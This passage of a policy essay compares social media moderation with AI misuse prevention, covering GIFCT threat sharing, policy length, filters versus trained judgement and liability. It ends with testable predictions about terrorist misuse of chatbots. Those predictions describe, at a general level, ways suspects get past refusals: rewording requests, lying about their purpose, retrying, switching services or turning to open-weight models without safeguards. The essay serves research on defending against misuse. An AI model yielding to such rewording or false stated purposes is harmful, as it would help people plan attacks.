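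Her strongest example is cooperation. Technology companies had no formal way to share information about terrorist threats until they founded GIFCT in 2017, after years of Islamic State propaganda. AI companies have not obviously been quicker, since GIFCT's Signals Community of Practice, which includes AI developers, began in early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. They did have an existing organization to join, and GIFCT was already running sessions where members' safety teams compared threats and working practices.

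In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) contrast Meta's roughly 80 pages of standards for social media with its AI policy of just over three pages, and note that OpenAI's guidelines ran to just over 1,000 words. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. They expect short bans on "disinformation" or "impersonation" to lead to the same disputes over interpretation that platforms faced.

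Longer rules might help a company treat similar requests alike, but they don't guarantee that it will enforce them, as Facebook's recent record on Islamic State content shows. Published rules are also a poor guide to how an AI model behaves, because the model learns its behaviour in training. A model with an 80-page policy could be less cautious than one with a three-page policy.

Heath wants to extend GIFCT's sharing beyond hashes to patterns of attack and signs that someone is misusing a model. Under his proposal, platforms, AI developers and governments would submit reports, analysts would check them, and the results would go back to the participants. As with hash sharing, one company's discovery could protect the others, but the protection wouldn't depend on their seeing an identical file. Heath is a paid tester for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company that interprets such tests, so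 he has relevant experience and a commercial interest in more testing.

The opposing argument is that AI differs too much from social media for these lessons to help. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* comes closest to making it, although it still treats the history as worth studying. Platforms mostly decided whether to leave a post up or take it down. A chatbot writes something new, so its developer has to decide what a good answer would be. The chatbot can explain the history of a weapon without giving instructions, or try to talk an angry user out of violence. A filter that only blocks or allows would lose that flexibility.

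The essay therefore argues that developers should put most of their effort into training good judgement and treat filters as a last resort. That advice is hard to reconcile with the evidence on the most dangerous subjects, where Anthropic's filters stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded against its trained model alone. Training seems better suited to the conventional questions that filters handle badly because the right answer depends so much on context. Developers can use a different approach for each kind of question.

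Carozza and Nossel also accept a legal difference. In the United States, platforms are generally not liable for what users post, but legal experts largely agree that AI companies won't have the same protection for what their models write. That could give AI companies a stronger reason to prevent harm than platforms had. Vykhrest adds that many AI products involve two companies, one that develops the model and another that builds a service on it. If neither sees both the user's account and the full conversation, each may assume that the other is watching for misuse.

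These differences make it risky to copy particular tools from social media. They don't weaken the case for sharing discoveries, updating defences quickly or employing people who understand terrorism, because those practices apply whether an attacker uploads a video or types a question. None of these writers has tested whether AI companies that follow this advice suffer less misuse than those that don't.

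### Predictions that could prove false

Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, offer nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. The moderation record is more useful for predicting everyday misuse, which is common enough to study without waiting for a disaster. It suggests five predictions, with thresholds that are necessarily somewhat arbitrary:

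1. **Simple methods will remain the norm.** Through 2028, at least three-quarters of the terrorism suspects whose published chat records show them getting past a refusal will have reworded the request, lied about its purpose, retried or switched services. The prediction fails if computed attacks or specialised software account for more than a quarter.
2. **Methods will spread mainly through teaching.** Most suspects who use the same unusual method will have a trainer, channel or tutorial in common. The prediction fails if many people with no such connection keep discovering the same methods independently.
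3. **Neglected safeguards will get weaker.** Suppose a developer leaves one copy of a hosted model's safeguards unchanged for six months and keeps updating another. Attack methods first reported during those months will succeed at least twice as often against the unchanged copy. Similar success rates would count against the prediction.
4. **Tighter rules will displace some requests.** After a company restricts one subject, such as firearms, suspicious accounts will ask more about related subjects that it still allows. The increase should be larger than among similar accounts at a company that didn't change its rules. If it isn't, users are probably giving up or leaving instead.
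5. **Strict chatbots will push organised groups towards open-weight models.** If the leading closed models come to refuse at least 90% of realistic requests for help with conventional attacks, investigators will find models without safeguards on a growing share of organised groups' devices within two years. The prediction fails if that share stays flat.

Researchers could use court records to test the predictions about simple methods and teaching, but the records take time to become public and leave out anyone the police didn't catch. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* discusses a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege he may have used AI in the planning, but most of the details are still secret.

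AI companies could test the predictions about neglected safeguards and displaced requests with data they already have or can easily create. They would have to let outsiders check the results, since a company has little reason to publicise that its safeguards are failing. Only investigators with access to seized computers can properly test the prediction about open-weight models, because a company that loses a user can't tell whether that person gave up, joined a competitor or started running a model privately.
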